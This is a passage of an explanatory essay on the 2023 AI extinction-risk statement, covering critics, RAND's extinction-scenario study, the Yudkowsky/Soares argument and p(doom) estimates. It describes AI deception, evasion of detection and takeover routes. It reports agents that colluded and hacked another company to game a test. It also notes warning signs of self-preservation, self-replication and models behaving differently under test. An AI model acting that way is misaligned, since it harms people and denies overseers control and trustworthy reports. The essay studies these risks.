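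In the preamble, the Center says it also wants to create "common knowledge" of how many experts take the most severe risks seriously. Something is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. If 300 researchers are privately worried and each believes that only a few fringe figures agree, they all have a reason to keep quiet. A public list of names would show them how many others are worried and which colleagues they can safely talk to, whereas an anonymous survey could show only the number. Hendrycks called the statement a "coming-out" for industry leaders who had voiced such concerns only in private.

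### What the signatories did not agree on

The statement does not specify how AI might cause extinction. It could cover a terrorist using AI to design a virus, or a superintelligence acting against people who had lost control of it. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023), published the same day, objected that the phrase "risks from AI" is ambiguous but suggests a machine acting by itself. People could also sign the statement without believing that anyone had found a workable way for AI to kill every human. RAND, a research organisation, later studied whether such a way exists.

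The signatories did not have to agree on a date or a probability either. Someone who put the chance of extinction from AI at only 0.1% could sign in good conscience, as could someone who put it at 50%. With 8.2 billion people alive, a 0.1% chance of extinction means 8.2 million expected deaths, somewhat more than the roughly seven million that governments have reported from COVID-19. Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, who is sceptical of exact odds of doom, signed the statement.

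"Mitigating" is just as broad. It could mean more funding for safety research or a worldwide ban on superintelligence, and the signatories would disagree sharply about which.

At least one signatory, the security expert Bruce Schneier, did not accept the part about extinction. Two days after the statement came out, he wrote in *On the Catastrophic Risk of AI*, "I actually don’t think that AI poses a risk to human extinction." He had taken the statement to mean that AI belongs in the same category as pandemics and nuclear weapons, and that society could surely spend as much effort on AI as on future pandemics, which he called "a really low bar". He admitted that he should have paid more attention to the word "extinction" and should learn not to sign group statements.

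Scott Niekum, who runs a robotics laboratory at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, had wider reasons for signing. In Michigan Public's *Experts issue a dire warning about AI and encourage limits be imposed*, he says that research on both short-term and long-term harms has fallen far behind the growth in AI's abilities. He mentions false arrests caused by facial recognition systems that work worse on Black people as a short-term harm. To illustrate the long-term risk, he imagines rewarding a robot for every inch it gets off the ground, hoping it will learn to jump, but the robot fetches a ladder instead. The same kind of mistake could be far more serious with an AI weapon.

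The list of signatories is good evidence that concern about extreme risks was respectable and widespread among leading researchers. It doesn't reliably indicate how many of them expected extinction, because people with very different beliefs could sign the statement, and people without such concern had no opposing statement to sign.

### The comparison with pandemics and nuclear war

Schneier's misreading was easy to make, because pandemics and nuclear weapons have killed many people but have never come close to killing everyone. In *Extinction of the human species*, a review of possible causes, ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins (2025) cite estimates that the 1918 influenza killed between 1% and 5% of the world's population. According to another estimate, diseases carried by European colonists killed about 90% of the indigenous population of the Americas. To end the species, a disease would have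 to reach nearly everyone on Earth and kill or sterilise almost all of them. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins consider it very unlikely that a natural pandemic would do this.

Nuclear war could be worse, because smoke from burning cities might block sunlight for years and ruin harvests. One group of researchers estimates that more than two billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than five billion after one between Russia and the United States. Another group expects much less smoke and a less severe outcome. Even the higher estimate leaves around three billion survivors, and ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins think it unlikely that nuclear war would cause extinction directly.

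Pandemics and nuclear war are mainly global catastrophic risks, while the 2023 statement concerns extinction from AI. Comparing them understates how bad the AI outcome would be and also implies that people understand it better than they do. People know how nuclear weapons kill because two cities have been bombed with them, but researchers still dispute whether the proposed mechanism for extinction from AI would work at all.

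A low probability could still justify equal priority. If a nuclear war that would kill five billion people had a 1% chance of happening over some period, the expected deaths would be 50 million. Extinction from AI would have the same expected deaths at a probability of about 0.6%, and someone who follows Parfit in caring about future generations would consider a much lower probability sufficient. But the signatories gave no argument that the probability is even 0.6%.

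The categories also overlap. If AI helped someone design a pathogen, the resulting deaths would belong under both "pandemics" and "AI". Engineered pandemics are more worrying than natural ones, although estimates of the risk vary enormously. ÓhÉigeartaigh and Higgins cite both a paper that rates extinction from an engineered pathogen as extremely unlikely and Ord's estimate of as much as 1 in 30 over the coming century.

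Hendrycks used the comparison mostly to make a point about preparation. He said in the press release that pandemics were not on the public's radar before COVID-19, and that countries had cooperated successfully to reduce the risk of nuclear war. His argument depends on AI being governable in a similar way, not on the death tolls being similar. Whether AI can be governed that way is doubtful, because governments own the world's roughly 12,500 nuclear warheads, while private companies build the most powerful AI systems and sell access to them.

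Lazar and colleagues objected that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. When they wrote, COVID-19 was still spreading and Russia's invasion of Ukraine had made nuclear war a pressing danger. They also noted that the statement omitted climate change. The omission proves little, because "such as" makes the statement's list of risks open-ended. But their question about urgency was fair in 2023, when many signatories probably thought runaway AI was a long way off.

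### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Critics had raised the most common objection, that warnings about future AI ignore present harms, before the statement was published. The pause letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models. Gebru, Bender and two of their co-authors on that paper (2023) replied on 31 March, in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, that the letter's signatories were worrying about imaginary "powerful digital minds" while ignoring what companies were already doing. They listed worker exploitation, mass data theft, a flood of synthetic media, and the concentration of power in a few hands. Margaret Mitchell, one of the four, called ignoring active harms "a privilege that some of us don't have" (Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

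Part of their argument is that attention is limited. If legislators spend a hearing on superintelligence, they don't spend it on the workers who develop post-traumatic stress from filtering the output of AI systems. Gebru and colleagues also argue that describing software as a powerful mind leads people to trust what it produces and to blame the machine for harm when they should blame the company that built it. Extinction warnings could do this damage even if they didn't draw attention away from other problems.

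Lazar and colleagues added that a "rogue human" with AI's help could probably do whatever a rogue AI might one day do, and much earlier. They also asked why anyone should trust society to handle future AI if it won't do the hard work of handling the AI it already has.

Hendrycks answered that societies can manage several risks at once, and in the press release he named misinformation and malicious use as immediate problems that also need attention. Price (2024), a philosopher at Cambridge, makes a fuller case in *Big bang, low bar*, which responds to an editorial in the journal *Nature*. The journal's editors had told people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". Price argues that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it must be before anyone can safely ignore it. Airlines have roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and he offers this as a very crude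 upper limit on an acceptable risk to the whole species. To dismiss extinction from AI, the editors would need to be extraordinarily confident that it won't happen, and he doubts that they had the expertise for that.

An obvious objection to Price's principle is that anybody could demand attention by inventing a terrible enough disaster. He replies that experts' estimates of the danger from AI are far from tiny, so his case doesn't depend on a minuscule chance of an enormous loss. The principle is sound, but it shows only that the risk deserves some attention, not how governments and foundations should divide their time and money between it and other problems.

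Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether extinction warnings make ordinary people care less about present harms. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 participants, of whom 9,300 were American and 1,500 British. One group read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Other groups read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read nothing. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

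| What participants rated | Effect of existential-risk headlines in an earlier experiment | Effect in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (scale of 1 to 5) | +0.28 | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | +0.12, not significant |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | +0.36, not significant | +0.07, not significant |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, not significant |

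The significance levels in the table account for the many hypotheses Hoes and Gilardi tested. The headlines made participants somewhat more worried about existential harm but did not consistently reduce their worry about immediate harm. Participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harm than existential harm, and that immediate harm was more likely.

The last row is the exception. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential risk rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, as the critics would predict. The effect disappeared in the third experiment, which deserves more weight because it was larger and every participant rated every kind of outcome, whereas participants in the earlier experiments rated one statement of each kind. But readers could not tell from the paper's title alone that one result had pointed the other way.

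The experiments are decent evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make the public forget about deepfakes or biased software, but they aren't evidence of how legislators, funders or newspaper editors behave. A survey participant can rate both kinds of risk highly without giving anything up, while a legislator who spends a month on one bill has a month less for others. The participants also answered after reading five headlines, not after years of coverage.

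Extinction warnings appear to have reached governments. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, responded to the statement by saying that his government was looking at the issue "very carefully", and in November 2023 he hosted an international summit on AI safety. Finding out whether this attention reduced work on present harms would require comparing legislation, research grants and regulators' budgets before and after the spring of 2023, to see whether money or time had moved from one kind of risk to the other or had grown for both.

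The two camps want some of the same things. Gebru and colleagues call for laws that make companies disclose their training data and hold them responsible for what their systems do, and a person worried about extinction has good reasons to support both. Gebru and colleagues also object to the concentration of power, and by 2026 Altman was warning about it too.

### Do the warnings serve the companies?

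Other critics suspected the motives of the executives who signed. Brian Merchant, a technology columnist, had argued in March 2023 that "apocalyptic doomsaying" was good marketing for an executive like Altman, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Prominent AI leaders warn of ‘risk of extinction’ from new technology* (2023). The idea is that a product powerful enough to end the world must be worth buying or investing in. Critics repeated the accusation in 2026, when researchers at Anthropic issued their own warnings.

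Another suspicion is that AI companies warn of disaster to get rules that protect them from competition. A large company can pay for licences and audits that would ruin a start-up. The journalist Alex Kantrowitz noted that the Center's funding was opaque, and speculated that the publicity about AI's dangers might be linked to executives' calls for more regulation. The Los Angeles Times adds that social media companies such as Facebook had earlier asked for regulation and were then consulted when officials wrote the laws. Lazar and colleagues thought the signatories' proposals would further entrench their own power, and warned against people who want both to profit from a dangerous technology and to be trusted to control its dangers.

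These theories do not fit together well. *Nature*'s editors claimed that the image of an all-powerful AI weakens the case for regulating the industry, while Kantrowitz suspected a link between the warnings and executives' calls for more regulation. Both could be true of different rules. For instance, a company might welcome licences for future superintelligence in order to avoid privacy laws today. But a theory that combined the two claims would be hard to test, because it would predict both more regulation and less.

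In December 2024 the journalist Garrison Lovely reasoned that if fear of extinction is good for the technology business, the heads of the biggest technology companies should be spreading it. He found that Musk was the only current leader of a giant technology company who had explicitly said that AI poses an existential risk. Satya Nadella of Microsoft said he was "not at all worried" about human-level AI arriving, or arriving fast. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had called fears of an AI takeover "more hysterical" than valid, and Jeff Bezos of Amazon thought the idea of an AI overlord was overhyped. Jensen Huang of Nvidia, who had gained more from enthusiasm about AI than almost anyone, said he had never worried about the technology at all. Nvidia sells most of the chips used to train large models, and its value had risen from $421 billion to $3.4 trillion in about two years.

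Lovely's comparison is strong evidence against the theory that the technology industry as a whole invented the extinction story. It is weaker evidence against the narrower charge that OpenAI used the story when it was small. Unlike Microsoft and Amazon, which already had customers, a young laboratory had to persuade investors and scarce researchers that its work was the most important in the world. Lovely also found that Altman said less about extinction as OpenAI grew. The only drawback Altman specified in a September 2024 essay was disruption to the labour market. This counts against the idea that warning of extinction is always good marketing, but a cynic could say that Altman stopped doing it once he no longer needed to.

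The lobbying over California's Senate Bill 1047 is a test of the other theory, that the companies wanted rules only they could afford. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to take precautions against catastrophic harm, so companies with that aim had reason to support it. Google, OpenAI and Meta all opposed it, though Musk supported it and Anthropic gave the amended version cautious approval. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

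In 2023 Altman and Hassabis signed a statement calling the reduction of extinction risk a global priority. Fifteen months later their companies, OpenAI and Google, opposed the first serious attempt in the United States to make safety precautions binding. Their opposition shows that they were not scheming to get this particular rule, but it also makes the signatures harder to take at face value. A company can sincerely fear a danger and still think a bill is badly written, or prefer national rules to state ones. But the episode suggests that the executives' concern was much weaker than their wish to avoid regulation, at least when they faced an actual bill.

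If the warnings were marketing, they also had an unwelcome side effect. Capital Brief's *AI leaders can't sell doom and expect applause* argues that AI company founders have told people for years that AI might replace them or worse, and now seem baffled that people believed it.

The dispute over the signatories' motives doesn't settle whether the danger is real. A person can warn of a real danger for selfish reasons, and many of the signatories had no product to sell. Hinton, for example, gave up a job at Google. Gebru and colleagues say that academics in the field largely depend on Silicon Valley money. That is a reason to look at each signatory's funding, but hardly a reason to ignore all of them, particularly since AI companies would presumably prefer to fund researchers who reassure people.

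### If they believe it, why do they keep building?

Lazar and colleagues present this objection as a dilemma. If the executives think existing AI systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. If the executives think the danger is far off, it isn't urgent.

In 2023 an executive could have answered that learning to control a dangerous technology takes years, so preparing for a distant risk can be urgent even when the current product is safe. That answer has been getting weaker, because by February 2026 Altman was saying that early superintelligence might be only a couple of years away, and his company was still trying to build it.

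The main defence, which Musk gives, is that somebody else will build superintelligence anyway. Hinton's remark about China makes a similar point, though he gave it as a reason not to sign the pause letter rather than as a reason to run a company. The argument is better than it sounds, as an example with invented numbers shows. If the chance of extinction is 10% when a careful company builds superintelligence first and 20% when a careless one does, the risk is 20% if the careful company stays out. If it joins and has an even chance of winning, the risk falls to 15%.

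But this assumes that joining doesn't change how anyone else behaves. If one more competitor leads everyone to hurry and test less, both risks rise. If each rises by more than five percentage points, joining is worse than staying out. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, says that competition pushes every leading company to spend too little on safety, because the consequences of falling behind are too severe. He includes Anthropic, which he had left two weeks earlier.

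The defence also justifies only a refusal to stop alone. A company that would like to stop but fears its rivals should be eager for an agreement that binds all of them. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and "broad scientific consensus" that it could be done safely (*What open letters have been written about AI safety?* gives the wording). The first signatories included Hinton and Bengio but not the heads of the leading AI companies. In November 2026 Altman proposed agreed limits on superintelligence. His proposal comes closer to what the defence requires, but it includes no way to enforce the limits.

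Several of the scientists behind the 2023 statement have since made specific demands. Krueger told the Canadian committee that the world was not taking the steps needed, and called for governments to slow or pause AI development internationally, if necessary by getting rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. In October 2026, Hinton and Bengio joined 400 scientists in calling for an international regulator and for companies to make AI security breaches public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

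Bengio also attacked the defence directly in *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, on 23 September 2026, saying that companies admit their products pose catastrophic risks but offer "no convincing technical solutions" and instead say they are locked in a race. Two weeks later, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, Bengio (2026) addressed the researchers he had trained and those who had learned from his work. He admitted that he had played down colleagues' warnings for years, telling himself that any catastrophe was remote and that others would find a fix in time. He called this "motivated reasoning", believing what he needed to believe so that he could keep doing work he loved.

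His confession gives employees good reason to distrust their own arguments for staying, since those arguments favour keeping an interesting and well-paid job, but it doesn't prove the arguments wrong. If everyone who cares about safety leaves, the people who remain will still train the next model, and they may test it less carefully. An employee can also see unreleased systems and object to a dangerous decision before the company carries it out.

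How much this is worth depends on whether managers listen. A safety researcher who can delay a release may do more good inside a company than outside it. But one whose objections never change anything mostly helps the company look careful, and might be more useful to a regulator or an independent evaluator. Benton left for METR, which assesses the safety of AI companies' systems.

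## RAND's study of whether AI could kill everyone

The 2023 statement left open whether AI could kill every human. Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, which is known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, proposed a project to find out. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and RAND published their report, *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, in May 2025.

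Vermeer describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* The team asked whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would try. The study covers only extinction, so it doesn't count a collapse of society or a future in which people survive but have lost control. Vermeer doubted that forecasts of the probability of extinction would help policymakers much, and the team set out to describe how it might happen instead.

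The RAND researchers started with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was "conclusively an extinction threat". They thought humans were too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered to be wiped out. Vermeer admits that he and his colleagues were sceptical about the danger, but the choice also makes logical sense, because one convincing scenario would refute their hypothesis, whereas no number of failed scenarios could refute the opposite claim, that AI might kill everyone somehow. Failed scenarios can't prove their hypothesis either, though, and the word "conclusively" makes it hard to refute.

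### Nuclear war, disease and climate change

The team examined three threats commonly regarded as existential. The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025) calls this war-gaming, though Vermeer describes something closer to ordinary analysis with some arithmetic.

RAND's researchers found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction with nuclear weapons. A government might build AI into its decisions about launching them, an AI might deceive the people who make those decisions, or it might take control of the weapons without permission. But even if an AI launched all of the world's roughly 12,000 warheads, Vermeer expects some people would survive. There are too few warheads to hit everyone directly or to contaminate all the usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the impact that killed the dinosaurs.

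Disease was harder to dismiss, and the team could not rule it out as an extinction risk or determine whether it was a likely one. Vermeer thinks someone could probably design a combination of pathogens that killed nearly everyone they infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But some communities would cut themselves off once they understood what was happening, and the AI would have to reach them or kill them in another way.

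If AI only sped up ordinary global warming, people could still live somewhere, perhaps near the poles. But industry can make gases that trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years, and a large enough release would leave nowhere habitable. The team called this "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", The Sociable reports. They said it was unclear what AI would contribute. An AI would have to organise chemical production on an enormous scale and hide it from international monitors.

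Vermeer's summary is that it would be very hard, though not impossible, for AI to wipe out humanity. This is fair, but the results are less comforting than it suggests. He and his colleagues started from the view that no extinction scenario would hold up, and they ended with one they couldn't rule out and another that might prove that view wrong.

### Killing most people and killing all of them

A pathogen that killed 99.99% of humanity would leave 820,000 people alive. Vermeer thinks a few thousand could eventually revive the species.

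| Share of 8.2 billion people killed | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 90% | 820 million |
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Even the last row could leave enough people, depending on where they were. Survivors with unusual immune systems would be scattered at random. If 99.9999% of people died, a city of ten million would have ten survivors on average, most towns would have none, and many survivors would never find each other. A few thousand people who survived because they were isolated would have much better prospects, since they would be whole communities on remote islands or in the far north, with children and with people who know how to fish and build shelters.

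The last survivors would also be the hardest to kill. Most people live in or near towns and depend on trade, so a pandemic or a famine would reach them without anyone seeking them out. Remote communities have less contact with the outside world and would try to cut it off during a pandemic. An attacker would have to find them, possibly years later, and attack again. Vermeer and his colleagues therefore concluded that none of their scenarios could cause extinction by accident.

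RAND's researchers do consider two ways that methods unable to kill everyone on their own could still lead to extinction. An attacker could combine several of them, or a small population could survive the attack and later die in a natural disaster that eight billion people would have withstood. The second is possible, but our ancestors lived through ice ages and volcanic eruptions for tens of thousands of years with a far smaller population than ours, though they were also much better than we are at living off the land.

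Someone who agrees with Parfit would see an enormous difference between 8,200 survivors and none, but a government has strong reasons to prevent the events in all four rows.

### What an AI would need

The RAND team concluded that an AI could cause human extinction only if it met four conditions. It would need to have extinction as a goal and to control important physical systems, such as weapons or chemical plants. It would have to persuade or deceive people, both to get their help and to avoid discovery. It would also have to keep working without people to maintain it, because it would still have to kill the survivors after society collapsed.

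Today's AI systems are furthest from the last of these. They run in data centres that depend on people for electricity, cooling and spare parts. *Why They Disagree* (2025), a study of the arguments people give for and against AI risk, includes a version of this objection from a speaker who expects superintelligence to arrive before AI can survive without human infrastructure. The speaker argues that if such an AI brought down civilization, it would die out too, and some humans would outlive it.

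This is a good argument against extinction in the next few years. It gives less reason for confidence in the long term, because a superintelligence that wanted to survive could wait until robots were able to run power stations and make chips, and people would probably be building those robots anyway. The objection also doesn't apply to an AI too reckless to care about its own survival. Such an AI might fail to kill the last few million people, but it could still kill everyone else.

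The four requirements can serve as warning signs, though some are much easier to observe than others. Governments would notice if robots could run an industrial economy by themselves. An AI's objectives are harder to check, especially if it can deceive the people checking them. A separate RAND report, *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, lists deception, self-preservation and autonomous replication (an AI copying itself without help) as warning signs that have already appeared in advanced models. But it finds no consensus on which signs are best. Developers do most of the testing, with few independent checks, and a model may behave differently when it is being tested.

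Vermeer recommends reducing the number of nuclear weapons, restricting the most potent greenhouse gases and improving surveillance for pandemics. These measures would help whether or not AI was the attacker. He also supports research on AI safety, partly because it would reduce smaller and more certain harms.

Vermeer rejects shutting down AI development, arguing that people care a great deal about its benefits and should not give them up to avoid a highly uncertain catastrophe. The study doesn't support this conclusion, because the team did not compare costs and benefits or estimate probabilities. Vermeer's argument, like Musk's, also leaves out the option of delay.

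### Weapons nobody has thought of

Vermeer's hypothesis was about any tools an AI might have, but his team tested only three. *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, a reply from the Existential Risk Observatory, objects that the team gave no reason why an advanced AI would use only those three. The reply compares the method to looking inside the mind of something far cleverer than the researchers and predicting what it will do.

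History supports this objection. In 1890 a careful analyst listing every way to destroy a city would have left out the atomic bomb, because nobody had yet discovered radioactivity. A study of known weapons can identify a way to cause extinction, but it can't rule out others.

A commenter on the Observatory's post replies that even a rogue AI would have a limited set of tools, and asks for an example of a tool that RAND missed. The request is reasonable, since otherwise anybody could answer any reassuring analysis by saying that a superintelligence would think of something. But the Observatory's main argument, that an AI could take control first and kill people later, doesn't depend on an unknown weapon.

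The reply gives the example of the Netherlands, which surrendered in 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam. That was 0.013% of the country's nine million people, and the same share of today's world population would be about a million. Conquerors rarely need to kill everyone, and an AI might get further still by using propaganda or paying people to work for it. Once in control, it could cause extinction by any method and at any speed.

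The ratio is a poor estimate. It leaves out the Dutch soldiers who had died in the preceding days. Other countries also fought on after far heavier losses, including the Soviet Union, which lost more than a tenth of its population in the same war. People who surrender usually expect to live, so an AI that wanted to kill them would have to hide that goal to get them to surrender.

The argument is much stronger than the number. Isolated communities are the main obstacle in RAND's analysis because the AI has to reach them while society is collapsing and its power supply is failing. An AI that already controlled the world's governments and industry would have neither problem. It could spend centuries reaching isolated communities, and nobody outside its control could rescue its victims the way the Allies rescued the Dutch. It would still need a reason to kill people who were no longer a threat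 to it.

### Death as a side effect

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute think an AI could cause human extinction without having that as its goal. They popularized the argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *The Problem* (Bensinger et al., 2025), which they helped write, sets out a version of it.

The first premise is that AI will not stop improving when it reaches human level. Computers have often gone far beyond people soon after catching up with them. Within a year, AI went from never having beaten a professional at the board game Go to never losing to the best players.

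The second premise is that a superintelligence will pursue goals, which it could do without having feelings or desires. To complete a long and difficult task, a system has to keep choosing actions that bring the result closer, and find another way when one is blocked. Companies want AI that can do this because it is useful.

The third premise is that the goals will very likely be the wrong ones. Developers train a modern AI and keep the versions that behave well in training, rather than writing its goals directly, and different goals can produce the same good behaviour. An AI that tells the truth because it values honesty may look identical to one that does so because its trainers reward it, until it has a chance to lie without being caught.

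The fourth premise is that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal. Almost any large goal is easier to achieve with more energy and materials, and people depend on both. People might also switch the AI off or build a rival to it, which would give it a reason to disable them. It would not have to hate people to kill them, as Altman also argued with his comparison to hand-washing.

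Bensinger and colleagues conclude from these premises that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, "the expected outcome is human extinction". They add that aggressive enough policies could prevent it.

This contradicts the RAND team's finding that extinction would require someone to aim for it, because the two groups assume different scenarios. In RAND's scenarios, an AI attacks people on a planet otherwise much like ours, so it has to find the survivors. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine an AI that rebuilds the planet for its own purposes, and a remote island doesn't protect people if the AI makes the whole Earth uninhabitable.

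Being numerous and widespread doesn't guarantee a species' survival. Billions of passenger pigeons lived across eastern North America, and people wiped them out by hunting them and clearing forests, although hardly anyone wanted them gone. But people have tried for centuries to get rid of rats, which can live almost anywhere, and have failed. Humans are more adaptable than either species, so the AI would have to change the environment a great deal to kill everyone.

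One way it might do so is by producing heat, which all machinery gives off. By a rough calculation that ignores changes in clouds and water vapour, releasing about 5,000 times as much energy as humanity now uses would warm the Earth by around 40°C. An industry that doubled its energy use every year would reach that level in a little over 12 years. The energy would have to come from fusion, huge amounts of nuclear fuel, or sunlight collected in space, because sunlight that already reaches the ground heats the Earth anyway.

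A speaker in *Why They Disagree* objects that the Earth lacks the energy and materials for a runaway AI, and that a system that destroys its surroundings destroys itself. The second claim is doubtful, because machines don't need food or breathable air, and engineers can build many of them to run at temperatures that would kill a person. The first claim is stronger, at least until someone builds the necessary power sources.

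The argument also depends on how wrong the AI's goals are. A superintelligence that cared even slightly about people might set aside a small part of its resources to keep them alive, as in Musk's comparison with chimpanzees in a nature reserve. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that nobody knows how to give an AI even that much concern for people. But nobody has shown that training on human writing and human approval leaves no trace of such concern.

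Someone can find every premise persuasive and still doubt the conclusion. If they give each of the four premises an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, the chance that all four are true is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. They would need more confidence in nearly every premise to call extinction the expected outcome. But 41% would still be an appalling risk, and even a 50% chance for each premise gives about 6%.

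### Undiscovered steps and slow institutions

Schmidt replied to Soares in New York that Soares's account presumes discoveries nobody has made yet. This is true of both superintelligence and the technology it would need to remake the planet. It is a good objection to anyone who claims to know when extinction will happen, but a weaker reason to relax, because AI companies are spending enormous sums to make these discoveries and are unlikely to announce beforehand which one will be the last one needed. Bensinger and colleagues said in August 2025 that they could not comfortably rule out AI more capable than any human within a year or two, but would be only moderately surprised if it took two decades.

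Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make a different objection in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They distinguish between inventing new AI methods, developing products that use them, and adopting those products. A laboratory can improve a model in months, but hospitals, banks and armies take much longer to change how they work, especially where mistakes could do serious harm. They therefore expect AI to transform the economy over decades. They also expect people and organisations to remain in control, and much of human work to consist of controlling AI. They consider the usual idea of "superintelligence" incoherent.

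By November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were putting more weight on AI's abilities. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), they call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but still argue that human and organisational change will set the pace of its effects. In medicine, AI may find promising drugs quickly, but clinical trials take years. They accuse many AI executives and some of the industry's harshest critics of the same mistake of assuming that a superintelligence would easily overcome such obstacles.

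They also doubt that AI will soon take over AI research, which many people expect to lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily checked answers and on open-ended tasks. When they had AI agents carry out open-ended AI research, expert reviewers clearly rejected the resulting papers.

Their account fits well with RAND's. An AI can't kill everyone without power over the physical world, and institutions decide how much of that power to give it. If armies and chemical companies keep people in charge of dangerous equipment, an AI has to deceive or defeat those people first.

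But slow adoption only protects people from an AI that needs approval to act. Even if a hospital takes ten years to approve a medical AI, another AI could break into its computers in the meantime. Institutions may also willingly give up control because their competitors are doing so, as in the gradual disempowerment scenario. Narayanan and Kapoor concede in the 2025 essay that they don't know what will happen after the period they describe. Their argument is therefore strongest against sudden extinction in the near future and has little bearing on the longer run.

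Kapoor and colleagues disagree with Yudkowsky and Soares most sharply about what to do. They want society to become more resilient, so that it can absorb attacks and accidents from AI systems that will be widely available whatever anyone does. Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to prevent anyone from building superintelligence. Stronger hospitals and better computer security would help against a terrorist or criminal, but would hardly matter if a superintelligence controlled the world. Anyone who thinks that outcome is likely will therefore find resilience inadequate, though it costs little compared with the harm it could prevent.

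### What AI systems can do now

In 2023, LeCun said the debate was premature until someone had a design for a system that could learn as well as a cat. The best-known AI systems at the time mostly answered questions. Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien (2026) write in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* that by September 2026, AI agents, which carry out long tasks by themselves, could do software work that takes a programmer hours. They compare the hacking ability of Anthropic's model Mythos to that of a nation state. A system can be dangerous without learning like a cat, though LeCun could still argue that a kitten learns to find its way around a house from much less experience than an AI would need.

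In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking part in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had been exchanging messages, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have done so mainly to learn how the test was scored.

This is evidence for part of Yudkowsky and Soares's argument, because the agents attacked another company without being told to, as a means to a different goal. It doesn't show that the same behaviour would become lethal in a more capable system. Of RAND's four requirements, the agents came closest to meeting the one about evading detection. They had no objective of killing anyone, controlled no weapons or factories, and ran on computers that people could switch off. People regained control, so this was not a full loss of control.

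The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of the evidence by a large group of experts led by Bengio, came out in February, before these attacks. The experts judged that current systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control for good, but were improving in relevant areas such as working autonomously. The attacks are consistent with this judgement, but they show how quickly the systems' ability to work autonomously was improving.

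In a more recent assessment for METR, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined Anthropic's claim that, as of July 2026, its models posed a low risk of causing catastrophic harm because of misalignment. The reviewers' best guess in October was that the claim was correct, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and to its training of the models to behave well, and called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Extinction would be a catastrophe, so their judgement implies that these models also posed a low risk of extinction.

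The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's own internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review but removed nothing from it, and Jurkovic and colleagues say they changed none of their conclusions while Anthropic was checking it. They also criticize Anthropic, which makes them easier to believe when they agree with it.

In November, METR published a second review, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), for which Anthropic gave it much more information. METR again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low. But it thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, which concerns how far AI can speed up AI development. If AI does speed this up, limited capabilities will not keep the risk low for long, and safety will depend much more on the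 safeguards and training that METR found unconvincing.

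## Expert surveys and forecasts: how the wording changes the number

Vermeer's team at RAND tried to describe how AI could kill everyone but did not estimate the probability. Many other people have given an estimate, which AI researchers call a "p(doom)", with p for probability. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) reports Yampolskiy's estimate of 99.99% and LeCun's view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". People who give different figures may disagree about AI, but they may also be answering different questions.

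### What a p(doom) leaves out

To compare two people's figures, you need to know what outcome each has in mind, by what date, and on what condition. Some people mean human extinction, as Axios notes, while others include the collapse of civilization or a loss of human control over society. The period may be this century or all future time. Some people also assume that somebody will build superintelligence, while others allow for the chance that nobody does.

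Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 50% chance that someone builds superintelligence by 2100. If that happens, she sees a 10% chance that it soon kills everyone and a further 20% chance that it permanently disempowers people without killing them. If it doesn't happen, she sees no danger. She could honestly give any of four figures:

| Outcome | By 2100 | By 2100, if someone builds superintelligence |
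|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 5% | 10% |
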